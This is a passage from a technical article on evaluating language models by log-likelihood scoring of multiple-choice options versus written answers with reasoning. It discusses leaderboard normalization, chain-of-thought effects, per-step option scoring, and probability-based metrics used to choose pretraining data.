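| BBH | Difficult tasks in logic, arithmetic and language | 3 | Log-likelihood, `acc_norm` |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 4 | Generated text |
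| IFEval | Instructions about format | 0 | Generated text |

BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) was a poor choice for direct scoring. In Sprague and colleagues' survey, chain of thought improved results on BBH more than on any other dataset outside the mathematics, symbolic and logic categories. One BBH task is to count the objects mentioned in a text. The leaderboard turned this into a choice among 19 numbers, and the model had to pick one without writing out the count first.

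MuSR's problems are around 1,000 words long, and Hugging Face noted that few models did better than chance on them. Sprague and colleagues found moderate gains from reasoning on MuSR's murder mysteries, so the scoring method, which leaves no room for reasoning, may partly explain the poor results.

The leaderboard rescaled every multiple-choice score so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 100, so anyone comparing its figures with scores obtained with reasoning must first convert them back. For MMLU-Pro, the rescaling subtracts 10 from the accuracy in percent, divides by 90 and multiplies by 100. Llama-2-7B's accuracy of 18.61% therefore appeared as 9.57, which puzzled a user in the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*.

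Two models from the company 01.AI appear both in the leaderboard's results on Hugging Face and in Wang and colleagues' table of reasoned MMLU-Pro scores:

| Model | Leaderboard figure | Accuracy by log-likelihood | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 39.1 | 45.2% | 52.3% |
| Yi-34B | 37.9 | 44.1% | 43.0% |

The chat model scored 7.1 points higher with reasoning, while the older base model scored 1.1 points lower. The two models are about equally good by log-likelihood, but the chat model leads by 9.3 points with reasoning. A reader who mistook the leaderboard figures for accuracies would see gains of 13.2 points for the chat model and 5.1 for the base model.

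Yi-1.5-34B-Chat also scored much higher than Yi-34B on the leaderboard's written mathematics test, with 27.7% against 5.1%. But reasoning isn't the only possible cause of the difference on MMLU-Pro. The leaderboard used a chat template for the chat model, which can lower log-likelihood scores, and Wang and colleagues' program chose an option at random when it found no answer in a reply.

Comparing a base model with its chat version raises the same issue. Yi-1.5-34B scored 15.3% on the mathematics test and its chat version scored 27.7%, but the chat version's log-likelihood score on MMLU-Pro was 1.5 points lower. The additional training evidently improved something that letter scoring did not detect. However, Hugging Face found that some other chat models did much worse at mathematics than their base models, apparently because they wrote too much.

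Direct scoring also makes drops in score hard to interpret. Llama-3-70B scored 19.67 on GPQA as a base model and 4.92 after instruction tuning, which correspond to accuracies of about 40% and 29%. Hugging Face wondered whether instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. But on MMLU-Pro with reasoning, the instruction-tuned version scored 56.2% and the base model 52.8%. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the model may have kept its knowledge and become less ready to answer without reasoning first.

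A test from January 2025 shows how the method can confuse users of reasoning models. The Hugging Face user csabakecskemeti ran the leaderboard's benchmarks and HellaSwag on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. It did not beat the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct overall. Other users suspected the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a program picks tokens. When csabakecskemeti changed it and reran HellaSwag, the score did not improve. Temperature could not affect the score because the harness scores HellaSwag by log-likelihood and picks no tokens. The lack of room for reasoning on most of the benchmarks may explain why the model did not do better, but nobody in the discussion tested this.

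### Did direct scoring delay the discovery of reasoning prompts?

The GPT-3 paper and MMLU established direct scoring in 2020, and there is good evidence that this method could hide the benefits of reasoning. Reasoning prompts became widely known in 2022. The scoring method may have delayed their discovery, but that is an inference.

BBH is the clearest case of hidden ability. According to Hugging Face, it consists of tasks on which language models did not originally outperform humans. Many of these tasks later proved to benefit from chain of thought, so the original scores partly reflected how the models had to answer. Li and colleagues' test shows that an early researcher who added a reasoning phrase but scored the letters immediately might have seen accuracy collapse and concluded that reasoning was harmful. Neither case shows that such results led anyone to abandon chain of thought.

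There are also reasons to doubt that the delay was long. Brown and colleagues had GPT-3 write its answers on tasks without options, so researchers could have noticed the benefits of reasoning there. Mathematics problems, where the benefits are largest, often require written answers. Even researchers who let models reason on MMLU would have found little encouragement, since GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly lower with chain of thought and the smaller models lost several points. The evidence that direct scoring hid progress is stronger for the period after 2022, when leaderboards continued to use it on tasks known to benefit from reasoning.

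### Scoring the options after the reasoning

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by letting the model reason first and then scoring the options. In the theater question, the model writes its calculation, the program adds "The answer is", and one more run gives the probabilities of the four letters. This always produces an answer, so it would have produced one for each of the 215 unreadable ScienceQA replies. But if the reasoning is unfinished, that answer may be little more than a guess.

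The resulting probability applies only to the reasoning that the model happened to write. For a question x, an answer a and all the reasoning texts r that the model might produce, the overall probability is

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

Suppose the model calculates correctly 80% of the time and then gives B a probability of 0.98. The other 20% of the time, it makes a mistake and gives B a probability of 0.05. The overall probability of B is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.79. An evaluator can't list every possible reasoning text r, but can estimate the sum by generating several and averaging the probability of B after each one. Direct letter scoring measures the probability of B without any r.

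Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, score the options after every step of the reasoning. Their aim is to predict whether the model's final answer is correct, not to raise its accuracy. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes its reasoning with one step per line, followed by its answer.
2. The program cuts the text after the first step, adds a short request for an answer and runs the model once.
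3. It converts the logits of the options' first tokens into probabilities that add up to one.
4. It repeats this after each later step and records the probability of the answer that the model eventually gave.

If the final answer is B and its probabilities after steps one, two and three are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.95, their average is 0.62. Yu and colleagues also use a weighted average in which later steps count more, because the model has usually ruled out some options by then. Step i of T gets the weight e^(βi/T), so a larger β favors later steps more. With β = 1, the weighted average in this example is 0.69.

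The tests used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge and the reading test Belebele. On MMLU, the weighted average had an AUC of 0.76 at telling Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers from its wrong ones, compared with 0.53 for a measure based on the highest token probabilities in the final output. For Llama-3-8B, the plain average reached 0.82 and the output measure 0.49, about the level of guessing.

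This result suggests a limit to scoring the options only once, at the end. If the reasoning already includes the figure of 243 free seats, the model will probably give B a high probability whether or not the calculation was right. The intermediate scores can show whether B had the highest probability throughout or only after the last step. They require one more run per step, beyond those needed to write the reasoning, and the options must begin with different tokens.

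## Why is the method still used, and how well does it work there?

Developers still use log-likelihood scoring mainly while they are training a base model. Before they pay for a large training run, they have to choose its data and settings. They often train small models on several candidate datasets and pick the dataset whose model scores best. These small models can't follow instructions or write a usable answer, but they assign a probability to every option from the start. The tests also have to use little compute, because developers repeat them on many checkpoints.

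A score used this way only has to show which of two datasets is better, not how good a model is, and should preferably do so early in training.

### Progress that accuracy hides

Accuracy on a question changes only when the correct option overtakes all the others, or falls behind one of them. Developers therefore also track the correct option's probability. There are three common measures, which they average over all the questions:

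| Measure | Value for one question |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if the correct option scores highest, otherwise 0 |
| Probability among the options | The correct option's probability, divided by the sum for all options |
| Absolute probability | The correct option's probability, without any comparison |

In this invented example, a model answers the same four-option question at four points in its training:

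| Checkpoint | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Other two together | Probability among the options | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 40% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 48% | 1 |

Between checkpoints 1 and 2, all four options become four times as probable, perhaps because the model has learned what kind of answer fits. Only the absolute probability shows this change. By checkpoint 3, the model has begun to favor the correct option over the others, so that option's share of the four options' total probability doubles. Accuracy first rises above zero at checkpoint 4, although the correct option gains only 0.04 in that step.

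Many developers express the absolute probability in bits per byte. This is the negative base-2 logarithm of the correct answer's probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better. For example, a four-byte answer with a probability of 1/16 has a negative log probability of 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte.

*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes the claim, common among researchers, that bits per byte is independent of the tokenizer. The tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the number of bits per token, so the measure is safest for comparing models that share a tokenizer.

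### Which set-up gives the clearest signal?

In October 2026, Qian, Samuel and colleagues at the University of Oslo published *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a large comparison of these measures. They used 26 models, each with 2 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. The models differ only in their training data, which is either web text or a machine translation of English text. They tested 11 checkpoints of each model, using 80 tasks in total.

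Nobody knows which set-up is truly best, so the researchers judged each one by three criteria:

- **Monotonicity:** Scores should rise as training continues.
- **Non-randomness:** The best model's final score should be far above the level of guessing, relative to how much scores fluctuate over the last five checkpoints.
- **Ranking consistency:** The order of the models should stay similar from one checkpoint to the next.

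They then compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice, such as the format, and counted how often each alternative did better. They repeated the analysis on three larger models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and much longer training. The table shows the win rates, averaged over the three criteria:

| Choice | 2-billion-parameter models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute probability | 93% | 63% |
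| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered format | 20% | 38% |

For small models, absolute probability was by far the most useful measure. For larger ones, accuracy beat absolute probability on monotonicity, with a win rate of 53% against 44%. The lettered format also improved, as expected if models learn to answer with letters relatively late. Including five solved examples in the prompt was better than including none at both scales.

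Qian and colleagues also show how much the set-up can matter in practice. They ranked six Norwegian models in two ways, both with five solved examples and the best result from several prompts:

| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Lettered |
| Measure | Accuracy | Absolute probability |
| Length normalization | None | Characters |
| Scale for each task | 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect score | Standard deviations from the task's mean |
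| Average | Over categories of tasks | Over tasks |

The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of −0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. Six models form 15 pairs, and the two set-ups ranked 12 of those pairs in opposite order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, came first under A and last under B, while the two models trained on translations moved from the bottom to the top. A developer could therefore have chosen opposite kinds of data depending on the set-up used.

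The set-ups differ in five ways, so the example doesn't show which choice caused the reversal. For small models, the researchers recommend combining A's cloze format with B's absolute probability and character normalization, which neither set-up does.

The researchers caution that a set-up can do well on all three criteria and still measure only a narrow ability, or miss differences in the data that matter later. They gave the criteria equal weight, and other weights could favor other set-ups. All four languages are European, and only the Finnish and Norwegian tasks allowed a comparison of formats. The three larger models also differ in architecture, data and length of training, so the researchers consider the changes with scale only suggestive.

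Absolute probability may also have a built-in advantage on non-randomness, because the study sets its guessing level at zero and a model that has only learned to write plausible Norwegian will already score above that. But this can't explain the whole result, because for small models absolute probability also won 92% of its comparisons on each of the other two criteria.

### Does a small model's score predict a large model's?

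A steady score is useful only if the dataset that scores higher with small models also produces the better large model. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models on 25 datasets in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. It counted one dataset as better than another if its billion-parameter models had higher accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks in the cloze format. It then measured how often results from smaller models favored the same dataset in each pair.

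Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the eight methods tested for extrapolating a trend from several model sizes led to better decisions for the same compute. Benchmarks differed widely in how early they became informative. ARC-Easy gave reliable results with very small models, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, became informative only with partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

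Using the correct answer's probability instead of accuracy helped most at the smallest scales. With such measures, small models could predict more than 80% of decisions on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding benchmarks with 0.01% of the large model's compute. Once the smaller experiments used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy tended to be the better predictor. This fits the change with scale that Qian and colleagues found.

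The total probability of all the options worked about as well at small scale as the probability of the correct one. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that this total may show how much text on a subject the model has seen. More science text in the training data, for example, could make every scientific answer more probable. A small model's score can therefore help researchers choose a dataset before the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

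*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examines why some benchmarks are better guides than others. It defines signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, and noise as the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last checkpoints, dividing both by the average score. Noise can easily hide a small improvement. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 1.7 points for billion-parameter models.

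The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models chose the right dataset. Switching from accuracy to bits per byte improved the ratio on most benchmarks. The last two columns show how often models with 150 million parameters ranked two datasets in the same order as models with a billion:

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, accuracy | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Same order, accuracy | Same order, bits per byte |
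|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 48.0 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |

The formula that Heineman and colleagues give applies the same measure to the small and large models. The 95.0% for ARC-Challenge therefore measures how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in larger ones, which is easier than predicting accuracy. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, switching to bits per byte raised agreement from 46.0% to 76.7%. But Magnusson and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer barely helped to predict larger models' accuracy in mathematics. The probability predicted well only when they also judged the larger models by probability.

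*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why accuracy is harder to predict. The researchers used the harness to test five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and measured how closely the score on each question followed training compute.

For about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, the correct option's log-likelihood had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. When the researchers divided the correct option's probability by the total for all options, about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further.

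Accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on how probability is divided among the wrong options. Suppose the correct option has a probability of 0.4. If the three wrong options have 0.2 each, the model's answer is scored as correct, but if one of them has the remaining 0.6, it is scored as wrong. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires predicting the probability of the most likely wrong option on each question. Averages over many questions are not enough, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only if one of them is close in probability to the correct option.

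The Brier score changes gradually, but it doesn't solve the problem either, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options usually rise together as compute increases. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. The researchers leave open whether anyone can predict each option's probability accurately enough.

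### A cheap substitute for written answers

Tests of mathematics and programming usually require written answers, which take too long to generate at every checkpoint. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold therefore looked for a substitute. They added wrong answers to four benchmarks to turn them into multiple-choice tests and ran both versions on checkpoints of eight base models. They also tried using the log-likelihood of the correct answer alone, which takes even less compute.

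The substitutes cut the time for an evaluation by a factor of more than 35 on average. The saving was greatest for the coding benchmark HumanEval, where the multiple-choice version took less than a minute per checkpoint instead of almost two hours. On GSM8K, it only halved the time. The next table shows how closely each substitute followed the written scores over a model's training, as an average correlation for the eight models:

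| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Correct answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.87 | −0.58 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| HumanEval (code) | 0.86 | −0.19 |

Qian and colleagues looked for a steady signal, while Hangya and colleagues wanted to predict written answers, so the weak results for the correct answer alone do not necessarily contradict the success of absolute probability in the Oslo study. Hangya and colleagues also added up log-likelihoods without correcting for length, and gave solved examples only for GSM8K. They could not explain why the correct answers on TriviaQA became less probable during training even as the written answers improved.

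GSM8K was probably an exception because its reference answers include the worked solution, which gives the model much more text to predict. When the researchers scored only the final number, the correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.13. Developers therefore have good reason to check a probability measure against written answers on their own benchmark before relying on it. Hangya and colleagues recommend running the written test occasionally. Using both kinds of scores from three earlier checkpoints, they predicted the next written score from the multiple-choice score with an error of at most 5.4 points.

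### How recent base-model reports score their tests

Recent reports mostly adapt the method to the size of the model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses two sets of tests. In experiments on models with up to a billion parameters, it measures bits per byte on the correct answers, because accuracy in mathematics, code and multiple choice is often no better than chance at that scale. For larger models, it reports accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter base model scores 94.7% on ARC.

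The main set of tests in *Olmo 3* also includes multiple-choice versions of benchmarks that normally require written answers. On Natural Questions, a collection of search queries, the 32-billion-parameter model scores 78.0 when given answer options and 49.0 without them. The multiple-choice version may be useful for following progress, but its score is a poor measure of how often the model can produce the answer without options.

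Two studies of new model designs score answers by the log-likelihood of each option's text. *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) uses this method for HellaSwag, PIQA and both parts of ARC. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) uses the cloze format and bits per byte for billion-parameter models. It leaves tests with lettered answers, such as MMLU, out of its main results because every model scored at chance on them.

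Other reports mix methods. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) scores MMLU by log-likelihood, but for ARC-Challenge the model has to write the option's label within eight tokens. Its base model scored 37.0% on MMLU and 31.2% on ARC-Challenge. Difficulty with writing the label may have lowered the ARC-Challenge score, so these figures don't show that the model is worse at school science. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) uses the harness to find the most probable letter on MMLU, but its comparison of base models also includes scores copied from other developers. It marks the copied scores, which may come from a different procedure.

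### Why the method has receded for finished models

Once a model can follow instructions, evaluators can test the answers that users will receive and let the model reason before answering. Some developers still use probabilities as a backup. For MMLU, the *LFM2 Technical Report* counts the model's most probable token as its answer if that token is a valid letter, and otherwise uses the most probable of A, B, C and D.

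Evaluators can't use log-likelihood scoring on many commercial models because the interfaces don't provide the probabilities it needs. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues tested eight models for *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, published in March 2026, but the public interfaces they used gave no access to token probabilities for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The harness can't get these probabilities from OpenAI's or Anthropic's chat services either.

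The researchers therefore used two methods on their 1,500 questions, each of which has three options. For the five open models, the harness compared the average log-probability per token of each option. The three closed models saw a numbered list of options and had to write only the number of their choice, in a prescribed format. These are the five highest scores:

| Model | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
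| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written answer | 90.9% |
| GPT-5 | Written answer | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Log-likelihood | 89.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | Log-likelihood | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written answer | 86.5% |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that closed models still lead but that open models are catching up quickly. The mixed scoring makes both claims hard to assess. The open models' prompt, as the paper describes it, contains the question but not the options. Omitting the options can seriously disadvantage strong models, as it did Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge. The closed models had a different disadvantage, because a correct choice in the wrong format counted as an error.

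The best closed model leads the best open one by only 1.5 points. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 1.1 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the lead would be weak evidence that the closed model is better even if both had been tested the same way. Raimondi and colleagues could have measured the effect of the scoring method by also having the open models write their answers.
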